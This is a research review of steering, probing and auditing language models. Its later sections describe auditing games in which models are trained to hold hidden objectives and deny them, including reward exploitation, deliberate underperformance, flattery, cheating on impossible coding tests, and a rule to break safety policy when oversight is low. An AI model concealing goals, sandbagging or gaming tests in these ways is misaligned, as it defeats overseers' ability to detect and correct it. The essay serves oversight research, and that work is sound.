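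On arithmetic problems, Dream had not yet written its answer at step 2 in 78 per cent of runs, and correct evidence given at that step raised its accuracy by 36 percentage points. By step 20, only 16 per cent of answers were still unwritten, and correct evidence no longer helped. In LLaDA, only 22 per cent of answers were unwritten even at step 2. When LLaDA's answer was still unwritten, correct evidence lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, so giving evidence before the answer is written does not always help.

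The reasoning the model had already written was a large part of the problem. Liao and Li used 150 multiple-choice questions that require combining facts, and supplied evidence at step 20. At step 24, they either hid the answer again and let the model refill it, or hid both the answer and the reasoning. The figures are averages for Dream, LLaDA and a newer version called iLLaDA.

| Intervention at step 24 | Accuracy with correct evidence |
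|---|---|
| None | 41.3% |
| Reopen the answer | 55.6% |
| Reopen the answer and the reasoning | 96.7% |

Reopening everything without any evidence gave only 33.6 per cent, so the improvement didn't come from having a second try.

To test whether the content of the reasoning was responsible, Liao and Li took reasoning written under false evidence and put it into a run with correct evidence. Accuracy fell from 70.4 to 54.0 per cent. The reverse swap raised it from 29.1 to 48.2 per cent. Scrambling the transplanted words removed the effect, so their order mattered as well as their presence. Reopening only part of the reasoning was less effective. In a development test with two models, reopening the answer and the three quarters of reasoning words that most affected it gave 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 99 per cent for reopening all of the reasoning.

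The last useful moment to intervene therefore depends on what the overseer can do. In Dream on the arithmetic problems, it came before step 20 for an overseer who could only add evidence, and later for one who could also erase the reasoning. Erasing the reasoning can also destroy useful work. It raised accuracy from 26 to 38 per cent when correct evidence had arrived late, but lowered accuracy from 64 to 38 per cent when the evidence had arrived early.

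Models also differ in how much needs to be reopened. On 100 questions with free-form answers, reopening both the reasoning and the answer, instead of only the answer, raised the share of exactly correct answers from 8 to 54 per cent in LLaDA and from 4 to 67 per cent in iLLaDA. It made almost no difference in Dream (65 and 66 per cent), because reopening the answer was enough.

Making a model open to correction also leaves it open to deception. When Liao and Li supplied false evidence in the multiple-choice test and reopened everything, the models chose the false answer 90 per cent of the time. A payment system that reconsiders a transfer after a fraud warning might also approve one after a forged assurance that the recipient is genuine. The method is safe only if the overseer has a separate way of judging which evidence to trust.

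### Would a plain instruction do as well?

Anyone who knows at the outset what they want can ask the model for it instead of steering it. Researchers have questioned before whether steering is worth the trouble. The subtitle of AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods by Wu, Arora, Potts and colleagues, includes the claim that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

Zhou and colleagues tested plain instructions on the two models that accept prompts. They put a phrase such as "Write about sports:" before neutral openings such as "I think this is". Each table cell shows control, with fluency in brackets.

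| Model and target | Unsteered | Instruction | Adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, positive | 69.1% (3.56) | 80.9% (3.33) | 85.4% (3.52) |
| LLaDA, sport | 13.9% (3.56) | 64.9% (3.40) | 99.3% (2.94) |
| LLaDA, informal | 22.2% (3.56) | 45.1% (2.71) | 69.8% (2.46) |
| Dream, positive | 52.2% (3.75) | 80.3% (3.50) | 99.5% (3.67) |
| Dream, sport | 13.3% (3.75) | 61.5% (3.73) | 100% (1.19) |
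| Dream, informal | 26.9% (3.75) | 20.6% (3.48) | 97.0% (1.76) |

Steering gave better control in every case, and for positive sentiment it also produced slightly more fluent text. But the text that earned a perfect score for sport in Dream was close to gibberish. A classifier can still label such text as sport if it repeats a word like "match". A simpler steering vector, added at every step without an autoencoder or a schedule, scored 95.7 per cent on the same task with a fluency of 2.95, so the choice of vector mattered far more than the timing in that case.

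The comparison also favored steering, because each target got one fixed instruction with no rewording, while steering got 20 strengths to choose from. LLaDA and Dream are small by current standards, and a stronger chatbot would probably follow "Write about sports" nearly every time. Steering can beat a single untuned instruction on these two models, but that is weak evidence that it beats prompting in general.

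When evidence arrives midway through generation, a user can restart the model with the evidence in the prompt, as with ordinary prompting. Liao and Li tested this on the free-form questions and got exactly correct answers 64 per cent of the time with Dream, 57 with LLaDA and 70 with iLLaDA, compared with 66, 54 and 67 per cent after erasing the reasoning and answer mid-run. Intervening during generation was no more accurate overall than restarting, which needs no special access to the sampler.

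## Does finding where information sits show where to intervene?

A common way to plan an edit is to train probes at many places in a model, find where they predict a property best, and change the activations there. However, changing the activations where a probe can read a property often doesn't change the model's behaviour. On the yes-or-no questions about sums, for instance, a probe recovered the model's current preference well, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed none of the final answers.

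### Facts and truthful answers

The objection goes back to research on editing facts in language models. Researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers that mattered most when a model recalled a fact, then changed the weights there to alter the fact. When an edit worked, they often took this as confirmation that they had found the right place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that causal tracing did not predict where edits would succeed. They also noted that a successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the tracing signal is stronger, that the behaviour can be changed only by editing that component, or that no other component would work better.

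Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the last point in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used Alpaca-7B, a small language model with 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Following an established method, they then shifted each selected head's output by the average difference between its outputs for true and false answers. Intervening on these heads worked far better than intervening on 16 random ones, which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

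But this method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to build the edit, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poor edit. To make the comparison fair, Wang and Veitch used training to find the best edit for any given set of heads $H$. If $r$ is the layer's running list of numbers and $o$ is the combined output of its heads, the edit is

$$\tilde r=r+\langle a,o\rangle\sum_{h\in H}W_h b_h,$$

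where $W_h$ carries the output of head $h$ into the running list, and training chooses $a$ and $b_h$. With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as an unrestricted edit to all 1,024. Random sets of 16 often did equally well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads chosen at random, and five of them were enough on their own. None of the five had an accurate probe.

The edits acted only through the chosen heads, but their strength depended on the term $\langle a,o\rangle$, which used every head in the layer. An edit to a random head could therefore still use information about truth from the other heads. Even so, the result shows that a successful edit is poor evidence that the property was located where the edit was made.

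### Urgent medical messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct language models' mistakes in responding to medical hazards. They gave models 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which described a hazard such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. Qwen 2.5 7B recommended urgent action for only 65 of the 144, but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. They then tried four ways of making a model act on this information. They tested one of these, concept steering, on Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts.

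| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector, layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The steering vector did best but left 76 per cent of the missed hazards uncorrected. Changing random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected more hazards (26) than changing the relevant ones, but also lost slightly more detections. Activation patching and the steering vector both added the average difference between detected and missed hazards, one layer apart, so they were nearly the same edit. It is unclear why the sparse autoencoder edit failed. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for it, but changing random features had no effect either, so the edit may have been too weak. The autoencoder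 was also not very sparse, with about 1,455 features active per token.

The gap between the information in the model and its responses is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers counted a hazard as detected if the response contained phrases such as "call your doctor", so they missed advice worded for a care coordinator, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better list of phrases raised the detection rate from 45 to 73 per cent. About 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed had therefore been detected, and the steering vector, built from the original labels, may partly represent a difference in wording.

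The probe's score may also partly reflect where the cases came from. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients' records. A probe that could only tell these two sources apart would score about 0.83. The probe reached 0.96 at the first layer, which suggests that much of the information it used was in the wording. The study is good evidence that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee a working edit, but it doesn't establish that the model understood nearly every hazard and failed to act.

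### Readable from early in training

A direction may become useful for steering only once a model has finished learning. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, examined this in six Pythia language models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using copies their developers released from eight points in training. The tasks were short questions with fixed answer formats. At every size, a probe could read the relevant variable almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.99) from the earliest copy tested.

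Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations at one place and measured the average change $e$ in the model's preference for the target answer. To find out whether the direction mattered, Xun compared this change with the changes from random edits of the same size:

$$z=\frac{e-\mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}.$$

In 43 of the 48 combinations, $z$ lay between −2 and 2, so the probe's direction did no better or worse than a random one. In four it pushed the model away from the target answer, and in one (the largest model at step 8,000) it pushed the model toward it. About two of 48 results would fall outside that range by chance. The four harmful results all came in the first 2,000 steps, so they may reflect a real effect, but the single success could easily be noise.

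Some of the early steering failures are unsurprising. At step 1,000, the largest model's own answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.52, so there was hardly any ability to steer. By the end of training, the AUROC had risen to 0.91, but steering still had no detectable effect. This later failure is more informative, although the measurements were least precise for the largest models.

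Xun's explanation is that the model represents the variable more and more strongly, but the direction the probe found has little influence on its output. In the largest model, the natural size of the activations along that direction grew 57-fold during training. At the end of training, the effect of the edit was below 0.11 per cent of the natural size in each of the three largest models. Part of this contrast comes from the measure itself, because the edit had a fixed size and so fell from about 26 times the natural size to less than half of it as the activations grew. Xun also tried edits of other strengths and found no effect, so an edit of the wrong size is a less likely explanation. A repeat on two OLMo-2 models showed the same pattern more weakly.

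### One wrong sign

When asked for the determinant of a 4 by 4 matrix, Qwen-2.5-72B answered 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a minus sign where a plus belonged, though the rest of its arithmetic was correct. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) uses such errors to compare locating information with controlling output in five models. The researchers collected 3,253 solutions to determinant and integration problems, some correct and some with a single wrong sign. They fed each solution back into the model that wrote it and examined the activations just before the sign.

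The researchers used the logit lens to measure how much each layer favoured the sign the model went on to write. In 70 to 100 per cent of the errors, depending on the model and task, this margin was largest in the last quarter of the network. They found a direction that separated minus from plus and subtracted it at the layers that contributed most. The table shows the results for determinants.

| Model | Errors with the largest lead in the last quarter | Minus signs flipped in wrong solutions | Minus signs flipped in correct solutions | Plus signs flipped in correct solutions |
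|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 42% | 0% |

A random direction of the same size flipped only one of 923 signs across both tasks, so the direction under study clearly affected the output in four of the models, but it had almost no effect in Phi-4. On new cases from both tasks, the success rate ranged from 4 to 93 per cent, although the highest figure comes from only 14 cases. Before these tests, Agarwal and colleagues had predicted that Phi-4 would be the hardest to steer.

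Phi-4's errors are the best located only in that they form late. About 15 layers contribute to the sign, so its errors are less localised, in the ordinary sense, than those of the other models. Counting the layers that contribute might have predicted the failure, but mapping where the sign becomes readable would not have revealed it.

The edit also removed minus signs whether or not they were wrong. Suppose Llama writes 100 minus signs in determinant problems and 10 are wrong. At the rates in the table, the edit would correct three or four of the wrong signs and spoil about 85 of the 90 correct ones. Improving the answers would require a separate way to recognise the wrong signs, which the direction does not provide.

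### Why an edit in the right place can fail

These failures have several possible causes, and a simple sum helps to show how they work. The lead $M$ of one answer over another is roughly the sum of the layers' contributions, $M=\sum_\ell c_\ell$. If an edit removes the contribution of layer $k$ and later layers respond by adding $R$, the new lead is

$$M'=M-c_k+R,$$

and the answer changes only if $M'$ falls below zero.

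When layers are redundant, meaning that many push the same way, each $c_k$ is a small part of $M$. In Phi-4, the median lead on determinant errors was 17.8, or odds of about 50 million to one. Agarwal and colleagues removed the variation in the 15 layers that contributed most, and the lead fell by only 1.34. Adjusting the strength of the edit to each case still flipped only about half of the signs.

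In self-repair, $R$ is positive because later layers make up for what the edit removed. Removing the sign direction from a single layer usually had little effect, but removing it from five layers at once lowered the lead in Llama by 4.25 on determinants and 7.09 on integration. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the layers compensate for one another. Redundancy alone could produce a similar pattern, so confirming self-repair would require measuring how the remaining layers respond.

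Some layers also have opposing effects. In Qwen-2.5-72B, layers 75 and 78 promote a minus sign whichever sign the model is writing, and layer 77 counteracts them when the answer will be a plus. The model makes errors when layer 77's effect is too weak. Editing only layers 75 and 78 leaves layer 77 as it is, so the result depends on the balance between them, which varies from case to case.

A probe can also pick out a direction that the model hardly uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) split the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder features. Removing features that mattered for both the probe and the model flipped up to 27 per cent of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only for the probe flipped 6 per cent and mainly changed the probe's reading. Removing the same number of random features flipped 1 per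 cent. Tiwari and colleagues could not distinguish the two groups of probe features using the probe's weights alone.

Even when a model uses a piece of information, that information may be readable in many more places than the one where an edit works. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives the example of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. A probe was informative throughout layers 0 to 15, but the paper locates the causal effect at layer 5, which the probe did not single out.

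### An agent that asks too many questions

Edits based on probes sometimes work well. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask for clarification they don't need. For example, a user says "ship the draft addressed to Sam" when there is only one such draft, and the agent asks which one. Four of the five models did this on more than 80 per cent of clear requests. The researchers labelled the unnecessary questions using a rule that imitates a human supervisor, and trained a probe to predict, just before the reply, whether the agent would ask or act.

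They then changed the activations $h$ only along the probe's direction $d$ (scaled to length 1), setting them to a chosen value $c$:

$$\tilde h=h+(c-\langle h,d\rangle)\,d.$$

The smaller edit set $c$ to its average in cases where the agent acted. The larger edit moved $c$ twice as far in the same direction.

| Model | Depth of the edited layer | Questions turned into actions, smaller edit | Questions turned into actions, larger edit |
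|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 20% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 81% | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 75% | 100% |

In Qwen, 95 per cent of the edited replies acted on the right item. Editing along random directions flipped none of the decisions at these layers, but this is a weak control. The researchers tried only the smaller edit on random directions, and it moved the activations very little because the two kinds of case hardly differ along a random direction.

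A second probe could detect whether the agent represented the request as ambiguous. In four of the models, this representation was correct even when the agent asked an unnecessary question. Changing it in Qwen and Gemma had almost no effect on the decision to ask. Zavattari and colleagues conclude that these agents correctly represent the request as clear but ask anyway. Phi-4, by contrast, tended to ask unnecessary questions when it was less certain.

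The researchers combined the two probes in a gate that steers Qwen only when the request appears clear and the agent is about to ask. The gate provides a way to detect when the behaviour is wrong, which the sign edit lacked. In three tests of 200 new episodes each, total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. The agent asked only two to four fewer of the roughly 93 useful questions in each test.

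On Gemma, however, another direction worked better for steering than the probe's. The researchers built it from the difference between telling the agent always to ask and telling it never to ask. With the smaller edit, it flipped all 76 decisions, while the probe's direction flipped nine. The probes were still useful for deciding when to steer, but trying several directions would have been a better way to find the most effective edit.

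Knowing the location was less helpful for permanent changes. Zavattari and colleagues trained small sets of extra weights on the supervisor's corrections, either only in the layers where steering worked or in all layers. On Qwen, training only those layers met every target in three repetitions, while training all layers made the agent ask too few useful questions. On Gemma, OLMo and Mistral-Nemo, training only those layers failed and training all layers usually worked. On Phi-4, training only those layers passed in only some repetitions. They wrote down two successive rules for predicting which models would benefit, and both failed on new models.

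### Changing a value the model computes with

An edit can change an answer without changing what the model computes from. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, separate the two by checking what happens next. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a list of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a single bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the internal representation of that bit and left the written token as it was:

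$$\tilde z=z+\Pi_U\bigl(\mu(\tilde s)-\mu(s)\bigr).$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the average activation in state $s$, $\tilde s$ is the same state with the bit reversed, and $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in 16 directions tied to the bit.

After the edit, the model applied the next move to the edited bit in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another. The same kind of edit in other directions had this effect in about 2 per cent of cases. When the next move changed, the answer changed to match, so the edit was not merely pushing the model towards one answer. Results were similar with Mistral-7B.

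The second experiment tested function vectors, a popular kind of steering vector that makes a model perform a task such as translation. The prompts contained worked examples with the wrong answers attached. On one task in Qwen, adding the vector produced 54 per cent of the effect of copying in activations from a correct prompt at every remaining layer. On one task in Llama, it produced 82 per cent. But the vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as large as the change that a correct prompt makes at the edited layer. When scaled down to the size of that change, they produced less than 2 per cent of the effect. In Qwen, several other directions worked at least as well as the function vector when they were made equally large.

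These vectors evidently push hard enough to change the answer without restoring the state that the model would normally reach at that layer. That may be good enough for a user who wants a translation, but it gives less reason to expect the edit to work as intended in a new situation. The successful edit to the bit is also limited, because the researchers had trained the model to write that bit at a known place, and few models do this for the quantities that matter to an overseer.

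### Safety directions for image generators

A direction found in one model can also work in another. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) computed a direction by averaging the differences between a language model's activations on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. They then used 27,000 harmless texts to learn a map from that model's activations to those of an image generator's text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into numbers, and added the mapped direction to the encoder's output. The table shows the share of pictures flagged as unsafe on 4,703 risky prompts, using a direction from Llama-3.1-8B and the strongest of three kinds of map. FID measures how far a set of harmless pictures is from a reference set, so lower is better.

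| Generator | Unsafe, unsteered | Unsafe, random vector | Unsafe, transferred direction | FID, unsteered | FID, transferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 28.1% | 3.8% | 29.2 | 34.4 |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 29.9% | 3.5% | 34.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 22.2% | 8.7% | 31.5 | 43.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 17.1% | 0.2% | 31.7 | 73.5 |

On Flux1-Schnell, the direction nearly eliminated flagged pictures and reduced quality modestly. The near-perfect result on Z-Image-Turbo is less impressive, because FID more than doubled and even a random vector cut the unsafe rate by almost half. Some of the apparent safety may therefore come from damage to the pictures. Gentler maps reduced the unsafe rate on that generator to between 10 and 13 per cent, with FID at about 42.

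This is encouraging for controllability, but we learn little from it about finding where a generator commits to unsafe content. The edit changes the encoded prompt before image generation starts, which is closer to rewording the request than to intervening in the picture. That may also be why it works so well, since the generator depends on the encoder for information about the user's request.

### What separates the successes from the failures

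Probe accuracy cannot explain the difference, because the probes were nearly perfect in both the successful and the unsuccessful studies. What the direction represents seems to matter more. Probes could read the agent's next decision and its belief about the request equally well, but only the directions tied to the decision changed its behaviour. The medical results are consistent with this, since the two edits that helped most came from the difference between hazards the model detected and hazards it missed.

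Edits also tend to work where later computation depends on the value being changed, as with the written bit and the encoded prompt. They fail where other layers supply the same information or where the answer is far from the point at which it would change. Whether an edit works depends on the behaviour as well as the model. The sign edit had almost no effect on Phi-4, but the larger edit changed all 24 of its unnecessary questions into actions.

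An edit may also fail because it is too small. Four of the five agents needed edits well beyond the usual range, and the function vectors had to go much further. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but small edits along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each strength. The largest of these edits was under 9 per cent of the typical size of the activations. Larger edits might have worked, but they would have risked damaging the rest of the output.

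All of these explanations came after the results, and they can't yet be used to predict whether an edit will work. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that layers with a fixed preference for minus are easier to steer than layers that amplify a choice already made. Their own figures don't fit this well, because Llama, their clearest example of amplification, had its signs flipped more often than Qwen, their clearest example of a fixed preference. For now, anyone who plans to rely on an edit has to test it on the model and behaviour concerned. *Representation Without Control* (2026) accordingly treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone.

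### Why a monitor can survive this objection

A probe can warn of a fraudulent payment even if changing the activations along its direction would not stop the model from sending the money, just as a barometer can predict a storm although moving its needle doesn't change the weather. The company can still respond to the warning by holding the transfer, but steering works only if the edit changes what the model does.

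Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe to flag cases for human review. At layer 23, it misclassified about 15 of the 400 cases. After the best steering edit, the model still missed 60 of the hazards it had originally missed, by the researchers' first method of counting. A reviewer could check every case where the probe indicated a hazard but the model recommended no action. The probe would first have to work well on messages from a single source, since it may have relied partly on differences between real and invented messages. Xun similarly concludes that the Pythia results support using probes for detection but not for intervention.

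The monitor still has to measure something that predicts what the agent will do. In four of the five agents, the belief that a request was clear looked much the same whether the agent asked or acted, so a probe for that belief could not have predicted the unnecessary questions. For the same reason, a probe that detects whether a model recognises a payment as fraudulent may not reveal whether the model is about to send it. The gate worked because it combined readings of the belief and the coming action.

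Wang and Veitch are more pessimistic. They argue that finding a property in certain heads provides no way to monitor behaviour, because changes in unrelated heads can alter that behaviour. This is a serious problem if someone retrains or edits the model after building the monitor, since the behaviour might change while the probe's reading stays the same. It is less of a problem for an unaltered model, where the reading only has to predict reliably what the model does next. Developers should therefore retest the monitor after every change to the model.

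Monitors can work without causal evidence, but they also benefit from it. If a probe relies on features the model hardly uses, as part of the truth probe did, further training could change those features without affecting the behaviour, and the probe would stop working with no outward sign. Training is less likely to remove a feature the behaviour depends on while leaving the behaviour unchanged. Redundancy weakens this protection, because the model could carry out the same plan through activations the probe doesn't read.

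## Do internal tools tell an overseer more than the model's behaviour does?

A probe that predicts a fraudulent payment is worth building only if the company couldn't learn the same thing more easily by testing the model or reading what it writes. Researchers measure this with auditing games. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator tries to identify it, both with and without a particular tool. The difference in success rates shows how much the tool helps.

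The first games used human investigators. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 in which three of four teams identified a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers earned rewards. Taylor and colleagues ran another with models that deliberately did badly in tests, and investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify those models. People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so newer studies use language-model agents, which can start afresh as often as needed.

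### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many responses. Others depend on the situation, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

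The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and trained other models on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version of this training used conversations with the confessions edited out, and the stronger version also penalised the original confessions.

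The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and add to its instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten possible behaviours, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, 35.5 per cent of runs succeeded.

Sheshadri and colleagues then added one tool at a time, with 16 runs per model with each tool. Five of the tools were white-box, meaning they needed access to activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and two steering vectors. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

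| Training material | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Rise from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | Stronger | Fall of 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Fall of 3.8 percentage points |

Across all four groups, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Steering the model towards honesty was much worse than the other tools. It cut overall success to 22.3 per cent because steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the investigator then followed up. By a rough calculation, the other four tools averaged 38 or 39 per cent, slightly better than chat alone.

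The most successful tools worked through prompts and outputs, without reading activations. Prefilling forces a response to begin with chosen words, user sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue a passage outside any conversation. On their own, these tools did no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues then added what they call scaffolding, in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts for the tools and returned all the results at once. Success rose to 51.6 per cent for prefilling, 53.2 for user sampling and 58.0 for text completion.

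Text completion succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents, but this probably overstates its value. Those models had learned to produce documents about their own behaviour, so continuing a document could reproduce the training data. A model that developed a fault by accident would not have been trained on such documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and trained more strongly not to confess, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

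The comparison between internal and behavioural tools is also uneven. The investigator could give the scaffolded tools hints about what to explore, while the oracle, the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens returned fixed reports on the same 50 generic prompts. Some of the difference may therefore come from better prompts.

No white-box tool helped the investigator find that some models flattered Anthropic's researchers, perhaps because the generic prompts didn't trigger the flattery. Scaffolded user sampling found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder training against confession, because the models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. An oracle that read activations from those conversations might also have found it, but nobody tried this.

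Internal tools sometimes made a large difference. With chat alone, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. It found the bias in 8 runs with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the oracle, but in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools.

A tool can also provide the right information without helping. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Behavioural tools caused similar problems. When the investigator had summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program, it questioned the model about a third as often and succeeded less. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues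 expect more capable investigators to make better use of raw tools.

### Explanations that are true, false or missing

An internal tool may get credit for information that the investigator could have obtained by asking. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) express the problem mathematically. Let $D$ be the behaviour seen so far, $V$ the model's explanation of it, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on that case. If $A_0$ is the best accuracy anyone could reach without the tool's output and $A_1$ the best with it, then

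$$A_0\le A_1\le A_0+\sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}{2}}.$$

The term $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the investigator already has. If a truthful explanation is enough to determine every decision, $I$ is zero and no internal tool can help, however detailed its output. The formula describes an ideal investigator, who would ignore useless output, but a real investigator can do worse with a tool than without one, as the honesty steering showed.

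To test this, the researchers trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts. Each copy followed its own hidden rule. In one scenario, a model might break a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third learned to give the true reason for their decisions, a third learned to give a false reason based on unrelated facts, and a third learned to give no reason.

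The investigator saw ten decisions and at most one other kind of information, then wrote a rule. A second language model used that rule to predict 90 more decisions. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were correct, with margins of error of about two percentage points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
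| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| What the model says when asked why | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful and did slight harm when they weren't. Gradients and relevance patching helped in every column, and the other internal tools gave no reliable benefit in any. Gradients measure how much a small change in each part of the input would shift the model towards yes or no, and relevance patching refines the same idea.

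Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason in the scores each tool gave the facts. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2 per cent in the logit lens's, where 47 per cent depended simply on which fact it was. The logit lens showed what the model had read but little about what it used. A probe can similarly find a direction that has little influence on the output.

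Relevance patching was better at finding the relevant facts than its accuracy suggests. It raised the investigator's score, which penalises both missed and wrongly named facts, from 62 to 78 per cent for models without explanations. But the investigator also had to work out the thresholds, such as a risk above 70, and the tool helped less with those.

The investigator in these tests had only ten random cases. A real auditor could change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changed, which would provide much of the information a gradient gives without looking inside the model. Zhong and colleagues name this as the natural next step. They also ran a program that searched for decision rules consistent with the ten cases, without using the model's internals. It scored 78.5 per cent on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching, although it had the advantage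 of being given the form of the rules.

Internal access helped most when there was little evidence. With only three decisions available, relevance patching improved accuracy by about ten points on models with false explanations or none, and its advantage shrank as the number of decisions grew. This favours internal tools for behaviours that an overseer rarely sees.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

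The lead researcher on activation oracles has since tested them on behaviour that arose by itself. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an automated system search for odd responses to real users' prompts and find their causes by editing the prompts. For instance, when asked to explain some code, Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 responses that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had evidently caused it.

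A language model acting as investigator then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. It either saw only the conversation or could also use one internal tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. The table shows the AUROC on 1,294 predictions about Gemma, with three language models as the investigator.

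| Investigator | Conversation only | Oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any investigator, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing Opus more tool uses or more positions in the text also made no difference.

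The tools' output made some predictions more accurate and others less accurate. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but they mentioned the causal link in only 3 of the 479 cases where the detail caused the behaviour. The descriptions also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that changed nothing and fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that mattered.

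In one of the failures, descriptions of Gemma's activations misled the investigator. A user had asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the investigator wrongly concluded that the default setting was irrelevant. Without the descriptions, the investigator had noticed that the name appeared nowhere in the prompt except that setting.

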